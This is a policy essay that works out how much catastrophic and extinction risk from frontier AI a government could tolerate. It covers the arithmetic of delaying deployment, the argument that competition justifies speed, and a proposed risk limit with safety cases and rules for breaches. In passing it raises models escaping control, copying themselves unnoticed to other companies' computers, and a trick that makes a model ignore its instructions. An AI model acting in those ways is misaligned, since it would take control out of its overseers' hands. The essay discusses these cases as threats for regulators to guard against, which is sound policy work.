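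The condition for a worthwhile delay is simple to derive. Let p0 be the risk of launching now, p1 the risk of launching in a year, and c the share of the technology's value that people lose by waiting that year. Launching now is worth (1 − p0) × V1, and waiting is worth (1 − c) × (1 − p1) × V1. Waiting is better if

p0 − p1 > c × (1 − p1)

When the risks are small, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the share of the benefits lost by waiting.

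Suppose the risk is 5% and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the technology would have saved all of them, c is about 0.75%.

| Year of delay | Risk before and after | Reduction | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% to 4% | 1 point | 0.72 points | Wait |
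| Second | 4% to 3.2% | 0.8 points | 0.73 points | Wait |
| Third | 3.2% to 2.56% | 0.64 points | 0.73 points | Launch |

The best choice is to launch after two years. Launching immediately would still be better than never launching, because a 5% risk is well below 29%, the maximum acceptable risk in Jones's model when AI halves the death rate and gamma is 2.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the risk, if developers used the time well. If the risk is 10%, the minimum in Evan Hubinger's estimate, and two years of work would halve it, waiting would remove 5 percentage points of risk. The benefits lost by waiting would justify only about 1.4 points, so the delay would be clearly worthwhile.

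Most decisions about speed are much smaller, such as whether to release a model now or in three months. Suppose a new model would raise everyone's consumption by 0.1%. On Jones's figures for Americans, that is $40 per person a year, or $10 for three months. If each life is worth $10 million, that gain justifies at most a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If the model also prevented 1% of the world's deaths, releasing it three months sooner would save about 155,000 people and justify a risk of about 1 in 50,000. These limits are thousands of times stricter than most in Jones's tables, because his models compare having AI with never having it, while a faster release only brings the benefits forward.

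### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds much higher risks tolerable. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die anyway.

His paper counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. By the simple rule, launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

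The 97% figure assumes that the thousandth extra year of life is worth as much as the first. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although it is an even bet if every year counts equally. He therefore also tests models in which extra years gradually lose value, and in these the best wait is somewhat longer.

The waits come from a version of the delay condition above. In its basic form, people should launch superintelligence once the risk has fallen to

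(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, m1 is the death rate afterward, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the formula recommends launching immediately when the risk is 5%, waiting eight months when it is 20%, and waiting more than nine years when it is 50%. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often shortens it because waiting achieves little.

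These waits are probably too short. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years. But most people die in old age, so only about 0.75% of the people now alive will die in the next year. Putting 0.75% into the formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to 6% and raises the recommended wait for a 20% risk from eight months to about eleven years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. If superintelligence would also make life twice as good, and people discount the future by 3% a year, the wait falls to a little over two years, whereas Bostrom's version recommends launching immediately.

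His conclusion about the best time to pause does not depend on this assumption. He suggests moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn more from testing a real system than from studying its predecessors. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work underground, shift it to the military, or let unused computing power build up and cause a sudden jump later. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly in favor of rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent".

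### People the calculation leaves out

Counting future generations makes a year's delay much easier to justify. If humanity could survive for another million years, waiting one year loses about a millionth of that future, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 1 in a million. Bostrom found in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view. But waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war. If these have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by at least 1 in 1,000 to be worthwhile.

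When Jones's models give the distant future more weight, a technology that halves the death rate can justify a risk of extinction above 90%, because everyone born later would also live longer. But this again compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If a short delay makes AI safer, future generations can live longer without such a large risk.

Bostrom's critics also doubt that existing people care only about their own years of life. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter replied that such concern looks weak in practice, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the existing-people view the whole of ethics, but thinks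 it may be part of a more complex view.

Kulveit also argued that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that one can analyze the trade-off without deciding who should choose. That is true, but a favorable result from such an analysis doesn't give a company or a government permission to impose the risk on people who would refuse it.

People would also answer differently depending on their circumstances. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left would gain on average from launching it if the risk were below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%.

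The acceptable risk also depends on income. In Jones's first model, with a gamma of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, an average American should refuse to run the AI, but someone who consumes half as much should accept. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the sick, the old and the poor therefore favors speed. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that these groups would get the treatments soon.

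### The argument from competition

Developers and governments often defend speed in another way, by arguing that slowing down would not make anyone safer. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, whatever we do.
2. Our waiting would not slow the rival or make its model safer.
3. Our own release therefore adds little to the total risk.
4. It brings benefits, such as profit, influence over safety standards, or keeping an authoritarian government from leading.
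5. We should therefore proceed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that pausing AI development is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he acknowledges that a leading company "accelerates the field", which contradicts the second premise. If a release shows rivals what is possible or makes them hurry, its effect on the total risk includes some of the risk from their models.

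To test the argument, suppose two developers, A and B, both follow it. With invented numbers, the probability of a catastrophe is:

| | B releases | B waits for better safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases** | 5.5% | 5% |
| **A waits for better safeguards** | 5% | Close to 0 |

The second release adds only half a percentage point of risk, because most terrorists need only one model. Each developer expects the other to release, so each correctly calculates that its own release adds half a point. Both release, and the risk is 5.5%. Together the developers have counted 1 point of that risk, leaving 4.5 points that neither counted.

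The way to prevent this depends on how much each developer wants to release. If each considers its own release worth 1 point of risk, it will release only if it expects the other to do so, and both would wait if they could verify that the other was waiting. If each considers release worth 6 points, perhaps because most of the harm would fall on other people, both will release even if they are sure the other would wait. In that case a promise to wait isn't enough, and someone has to penalize the release. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) warns that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, even if they value their own survival.

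The argument from competition holds in some cases. If anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, releasing a similar one may add almost nothing to the risk of misuse. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each developer's system might escape independently. If each of two systems has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the second raises the total risk from 5% to nearly 10%.

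A government can apply the argument only to foreign rivals, since it could restrain all of its own developers at once. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. So even if China never slowed down, the United States could use some of that lead to make its models safer and still stay ahead. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when the competitor catches up, though he notes that a close race leaves little time for one.

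People disagree about whether a few months would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks this would take many years of slower development and therefore probably an agreement with China. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates. If China refused and was determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. He therefore uses the argument from competition only as a last resort, after testing its first premise.

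### What Anthropic's delay achieved

Anthropic recently slowed down on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei, its CEO, called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

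The AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's delay of one training run slowed progress toward dangerous capabilities. According to Lifland, its model gives a median of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its other research.

The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from observation, and its authors want a much longer slowdown. It also measures only the delay and omits any benefit from better security or alignment, which could be worth more than the lost time. At 0.75% a year, postponing AI's benefits by two and a half days reduces their value by about 0.005%, so the delay was worthwhile for the world if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 20,000. Anthropic itself may have lost much more, because its competitors kept going.

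Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland predicts that if the company did this throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for all frontier developers, would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model from Lifland's group and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

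## What a defensible public risk tolerance for frontier AI would contain

Calculations of how much risk the benefits of AI could justify range from about 1 in a million to 97%, depending on the assumptions. A government that publishes a limit has to choose one figure and decide how much of that risk each developer may create, what evidence to accept, and what happens when the evidence falls short.

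### Existing proposals

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has proposed a limit on the risk of human extinction. In testimony from December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the human race would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", based on the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. Nuclear regulators similarly compared reactors with risks people already ran. But the limit depends on which existing risk is used for comparison. People also live with the risk of nuclear war, which is probably far more likely than a giant asteroid strike, so a government that started there would set a much looser limit.

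In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reached a similar figure by comparing AI with nuclear power. He argued that if a nuclear meltdown is acceptable at 1 in 10 million a year, extinction is acceptable only at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. His starting point is questionable because the US benchmark for reactor core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser. Making the limit only 10 to 100 times stricter also seems too little for an event that would kill 8 billion people.

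In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give an illustrative threshold for a smaller disaster, without deriving it. In their example, an AI system is too dangerous if it has a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of killing at least 1,000 people in one event. Existing rules would offer little guidance because they differ so much. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a British rule on transporting dangerous substances that treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. A Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels treats even 1 in a billion as unacceptable.

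Other proposals contain no usable figure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sets its limits by capability. A model crosses the limit for weapons of mass destruction if it is "substantially more useful than baseline sources" such as scientific literature. A developer can test for that, but the paper defines "substantial" only as more than detectable. The researchers want likelihoods added later, and their sample thresholds have "x%" in place of numbers. Their advice on caution is more useful. For example, they suggest keeping a model whose weights will be public well below the ability of a human expert, perhaps at half that level.

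*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. In its illustrative example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. The paper would leave benefits out of the calculation until researchers can measure them better, whereas the FRONTIER Act's balancing test includes them.

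Behrens and Özcan, writing for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, are more concerned with who chooses the number. AI developers currently define acceptable risk themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call an "inversion" of the practice in older industries.

### An illustrative rule

A government could combine these ideas in a rule like this one:

> The frontier models of all developers in this country, with their safeguards in place, must not together add more than 0.01/N to the yearly probability of an event that kills N or more people anywhere in the world. The limit applies to every N from 50 upward, and the baseline is a world without frontier AI. Each developer receives a share of the limit. A developer may not release a model or use it internally until it has convinced an independent regulator that the developer will stay within its share. The legislature sets the limit and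 reviews it every two years.

The formula is the simplest F-N line through the British criterion for industrial sites, and it gives these limits:

| An event that kills at least | Highest yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 50 people | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 people | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 people | 1 in a million |
| 1 million people | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 million people | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion people | 1 in 800 billion |

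The lower rows extend the line far beyond its intended use. A yearly chance of 1 in 800 billion amounts to one expected extinction every 800 billion years, nearly sixty times the age of the universe. The formula produces this figure, but nobody has shown that it reflects what society would tolerate.

The British criterion also applies to each site separately. If a country had 500 sites at the limit, an accident that killed 50 or more people would happen about once every ten years. The illustrative rule treats a country's whole AI industry as a single site, which makes it much stricter.

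One measure of the limit's strictness is the number of expected deaths it allows. An industry exactly at the limit would cause about 0.2 expected deaths a year worldwide, because each doubling of the death toll along the line adds about 0.007 and there are about 27 doublings between 50 and 8 billion. Russell's limit would allow 80 expected deaths a year from extinction alone.

At the other extreme, the balancing test could allow a nearly 4% chance of a million deaths, which is almost four million times the limit in the table. But the table's limit covers all of a country's models for one year, while the test applies to one model over a period the bill doesn't specify. If ten models with that risk were in use at once, each for two years, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 18% a year, or 18 million times the limit.

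The proposals are easier to compare as multiples of the line:

| Limit | Deaths | Probability | Multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, one AI system | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million a year | 0.01 |
| British criterion, one industrial site | 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 |
| Russell, all AI | 8 billion | 1 in 100 million a year | 8,000 |
| Balancing test, one model with $500 billion in benefits | 1 million | 1 in 26, no period stated | 3.8 million |

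There is a good case for a multiple above 1. At 1, the rule would block a medical model that saved 10,000 lives a year if it also added a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing a million people, which is only 0.1 expected deaths a year. A multiple of 1,000 would allow this model. It would allow a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths and a 1 in 800 million chance of extinction, but also a disaster with 50 deaths every five years. A government that chose 1,000 would therefore also need the British duty to keep reducing risk below the limit. The calculations below use a multiple of 1. Whatever multiple a government chooses, publishing it would let people see how much extra risk the government accepts for AI's benefits.

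### Dividing the limit among developers

Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions of AI risk often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together. A national limit therefore needs a way to divide the risk. For events that kill at least 10,000 people, the limit is 1 in a million a year, and a regulator could divide it like this:

1. It sets half aside for dangers that nobody has thought of and for models that are already public, leaving 1 in 2 million.
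2. It divides the rest equally among biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, so each gets 1 in 6 million.
3. It gives each of five developers an equal share, 1 in 30 million.
4. Each developer has three models in use and divides its share equally among them, which gives each model 1 in 90 million for each kind of harm.

Equal shares are simple, but a company with a billion users would get the same share as one with a million. Shares based on revenue would favor the largest companies and make it hard for new ones to enter. An auction would give the shares to whoever values them most and raise money that the government could spend on defenses such as vaccines. It would also let a rich company buy the right to endanger people, though the regulator could limit this by capping each company's holdings.

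Adding the shares together may overstate the danger from misuse, because misuse risks overlap between models much more than loss-of-control risks do. A regulator could therefore allow larger shares for misuse if it can show how much the risks overlap.

### From a share to a capability threshold

A developer can't test directly for a 1 in 90 million chance of a massacre. To turn its share into something it can test, it needs a model of how the harm would happen. The EU example earlier assumed that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that one in a thousand of those that master a difficult laboratory procedure goes on to kill at least 10,000 people. If a share s of novices master the procedure only because of the AI model, the added risk is

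20 × s × 0.001

This stays below 1 in 90 million only if s is less than about 1 in 1.8 million.

No practical test of novices could show a success rate as low as 1 in 1.8 million. The Berkeley researchers suggest that a developer could compare the upper end of the confidence interval, rather than the average, with the limit. If none of 300 novices succeed, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is still about 1%. To get it down to 1 in 1.8 million, the developer would have to test 5.4 million people with no successes. If the limit were 1,000 times higher, it would have to test 5,400, which is expensive but conceivable.

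Safeguards could close the gap in principle. If a model let 20% of novices succeed, the yearly risk would be 1 in 250, and safeguards would have to reduce it by a factor of 360,000. Two independent safeguards that each failed once in 600 attempts would be enough. But a single trick that made the model ignore its instructions might defeat both at once. The Berkeley recommendations call almost all current safeguards inadequate or unreliable, and would not count them toward some thresholds.

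Under the illustrative rule, the capability threshold for biology would therefore be close to "no detectable help beyond public sources" in practice. The threshold could be looser with better information. For example, if an intelligence agency showed that only two groups a year were trying, the permitted share of novices would be ten times as large.

Estimates of loss-of-control risk have no count of attackers to start from. Caputo and colleagues consider the severity of such risks hard to estimate, and suggest defining tiers by scenario where severity can't be quantified. For instance, a regulator could ask whether a model can copy itself to another company's computers without anyone noticing. The Berkeley researchers would put the threshold several steps before self-replication, so that a developer has time to react.

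The regulator should keep the risk limit separate from these thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends the same to companies. Then, if a new way to misuse models appears, the regulator can tighten the thresholds without reopening the debate about how much risk to accept.

### What a developer would have to show

Since tests alone cannot show that a model meets the limit, the developer would also need a safety case. According to Buhl and colleagues, this structured argument has four parts:

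- The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model.
- The objectives define "safe enough", for example as staying within a risk limit.
- The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence supports each claim, and includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave.

In one example of a safety case, testers show that a model lacks the abilities a catastrophe would require. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and for some additional training. Once this allowance is used up, the developer has to write a new case.

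Connecting the tests to the number is the difficult part. Even if a model failed every test for dangerous capabilities, the regulator would still need a reason to believe that it has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 1,000 people. Risk modeling is meant to supply that reason, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find that current work is fragmented among capability tests, safety cases and partial numerical studies. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a safety case built on current practice would probably miss some kinds of misuse.

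Critics argue that safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. A regulator could pay a second team to write the opposing case, arguing that the model is dangerous, which would at least show which claims in the original lack evidence.

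The illustrative rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell urged in a statement to a US Senate forum and as Buhl and colleagues recommend. Who bears the burden matters a lot when tests are inconclusive, as they were for most of the models that testers in Shanghai assessed for biological risks.

The standard of proof could rise with the size of the disaster, in line with Caputo and colleagues' proposal for larger safety margins in higher tiers. For events that kill fewer than 1,000 people, the regulator might require only that the average of several independent estimates fall below the limit. For larger events, it might require even the upper end of the estimates to fall below it. The rule would then be harder to meet, but nobody can correct mistakes about the largest disasters afterward.

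### Who should choose the number

Caputo and colleagues want public deliberation and governments to settle how much risk society accepts, and suggest surveying affected people as one way to begin.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death from flying at 1 in 30 million per flight. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so the annual limit depends on how many flights' worth of risk AI may impose on each person. At one flight a year, the limit for extinction is 1 in 30 million a year, which is about three times looser than Russell's and 27,000 times the illustrative line. At twenty flights a year, it is 1 in 1.5 million.

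Two other questions were about giving up benefits to lower risk. Eighty percent of people would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers are much more cautious than calculations based on life expectancy, such as Bostrom's, in which 20 extra years justify a risk of up to 33%. Similarly, if AI could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would deprive people alive today of about 7% of its benefits, which is more than the 4.5 percentage points of risk the delay would remove. Most respondents still preferred to wait, perhaps because they doubt that AI would bring such large benefits or because they care about what happens after their own deaths.

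The survey is evidence against accepting risks of several percent, but it can't show what limit people would set. Its questions about trade-offs don't go below 0.5%, and few people could say offhand whether they would prefer a limit of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million. The choices were also hypothetical, and Australians may differ from people in countries that expect to earn more from AI.

A citizens' assembly could go further. Organizers choose residents by lot, and the members question experts over several weekends before they vote. Ireland held one on abortion before its 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could compare specific cases, such as a model that would speed up cancer research by a year but add a 1 in a million chance of a pandemic. Its members would have time to learn what such a probability means. The organizers could still sway the result through the experts and comparisons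 they choose. The legislature should therefore treat the assembly's conclusion as advice and vote on the limit itself, so that voters know whom to hold responsible.

### People in other countries

A vote in one country can't authorize a risk to everyone else. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) reports Russell's warning that technology companies are gambling recklessly with humanity's future. The people exposed to that gamble haven't agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one possible acceptance criterion, but nobody could obtain it from 8 billion people, and requiring it would let any one of them veto the technology.

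A government could meet weaker obligations. The illustrative rule counts deaths abroad the same as deaths at home, which only requires the government to set a stricter limit. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a country planning a project such as a nuclear plant to notify other member countries that the project might significantly affect, and to consider their comments. Governments could do the same before they approve a frontier model, although they would have to notify the whole world. They could also promise poorer countries early access to the medicines and software defenses that AI produces, so that people there share in the benefits as well as the risk.

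A severity band based on a share of the affected country's output would be fairer than one based on a fixed sum. Damage of $1 billion is about 18 minutes of American economic output, but more than a month of output for a country that produces $10 billion a year. The Berkeley researchers similarly argue that infrastructure damage a rich country could absorb may be catastrophic elsewhere.

Even a generous national limit fails to protect people abroad if every country sets its own. If ten countries used the illustrative rule, everyone would face up to ten times the risk it was meant to allow. Governments would have to agree on a world total and divide it, and a country with no AI industry would have good reason to ask for a share. It could perhaps sell that share, or leave it unused to lower the total risk.

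### Reviews and breaches

The estimates need more frequent review than the limit. A model can become more dangerous without changing, for example if a new terrorist group forms or someone finds a way around its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues therefore want reassessment whenever the threats change or new tools make an old model more capable. The regulator could require a new estimate every six months and after any serious incident. The legislature would review the limit every two years and could loosen it between reviews only by holding a public vote. Otherwise ministers might relax the limit whenever a popular model exceeded it.

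The regulator could spend two years applying the rule to models already on the market before making it binding, as US nuclear regulators did with their safety goals. This would show whether independent teams reach similar risk estimates. If their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, the regulator would know it needed better methods or wider safety margins.

There is less agreement about what should follow a breach. In the survey that the OECD helped to conduct, Schuett and colleagues found that most experts wanted a company to disclose a breach publicly and inform the authorities, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Disclosure alone would leave the danger in place, so the illustrative rule could require more:

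- If a developer has not released a model, it keeps the model back until a new safety case succeeds.
- If a released model exceeds its share, the developer limits it to vetted users within days, adds safeguards and submits a new estimate within a month. If the new estimate is still too high, the regulator withdraws the model.
- If the national total exceeds the limit, no developer may release a more capable model, and the regulator reduces everyone's share.

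British nuclear regulators already have a comparable power. According to Behrens and Özcan, they can revoke the license of a plant that is too dangerous, and the plant must stay shut until they approve a new safety case. The Berkeley recommendations cite a survey in which almost 97% of AI experts thought an immediate halt to development or deployment was technically feasible. The main exception is a model with public weights. Such a model would have to meet the limit before release, with no credit for safeguards that users can remove.

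### If no current model could pass

Developers would object that no current frontier model could meet the illustrative limit, and they would probably be right. Even in the lowest forecast cited earlier, the chance of AI killing 800 million people is above 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit for that many deaths is 1 in 80 billion a year, so the forecast risk is about 800,000 times the limit. Russell made a similar comparison with his own limit and concluded that current systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

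Whether this is a fault in the limit depends partly on whether a harmless system could pass. A language model from 2019, which could barely write a coherent page, couldn't escape from its developer or help anyone make a weapon. Its safety case would be short and convincing, at least for disasters that kill up to 10,000 people. If an old model can pass at that level and a new one can't, the limit is working, and the public learns from the failure that the new model is too dangerous or that its developer doesn't understand it well enough to show otherwise. Either would be a good reason not to release it.

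For the largest disasters, the limit itself is part of the problem. Suppose reviewers miss a serious mistake in one safety case in 1,000, and a model with a faulty case has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing extinction. Such mistakes then add a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, however low the risk estimated in the safety case. No single argument of that quality could support a claim of 1 in 800 billion, or even Russell's 1 in 100 million. Several arguments would help, but only if they didn't share the same mistake. A government could reasonably set a looser limit for extinction that careful work might meet. Or it could keep the strict limit and admit that, for now, this amounts to a ban on any model that could plausibly escape human control.

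A limit that today's AI industry fails would also be unusual, because regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical sites mostly chose limits that existing designs met or nearly met. An AI regulator could start with a looser limit and tighten it on a published schedule. For a disaster that kills a million people, the limit might begin at 1 in 1,000 a year and become ten times stricter every two years, reaching 1 in 100 million after a decade. Developers would then know how much safer their models had to become and by when. At first, the government would have to say publicly that it accepts 1,000 expected deaths a year from such disasters, which few ministers would want to do. But if the more pessimistic experts are right, governments already accept at least that much risk by allowing today's models.
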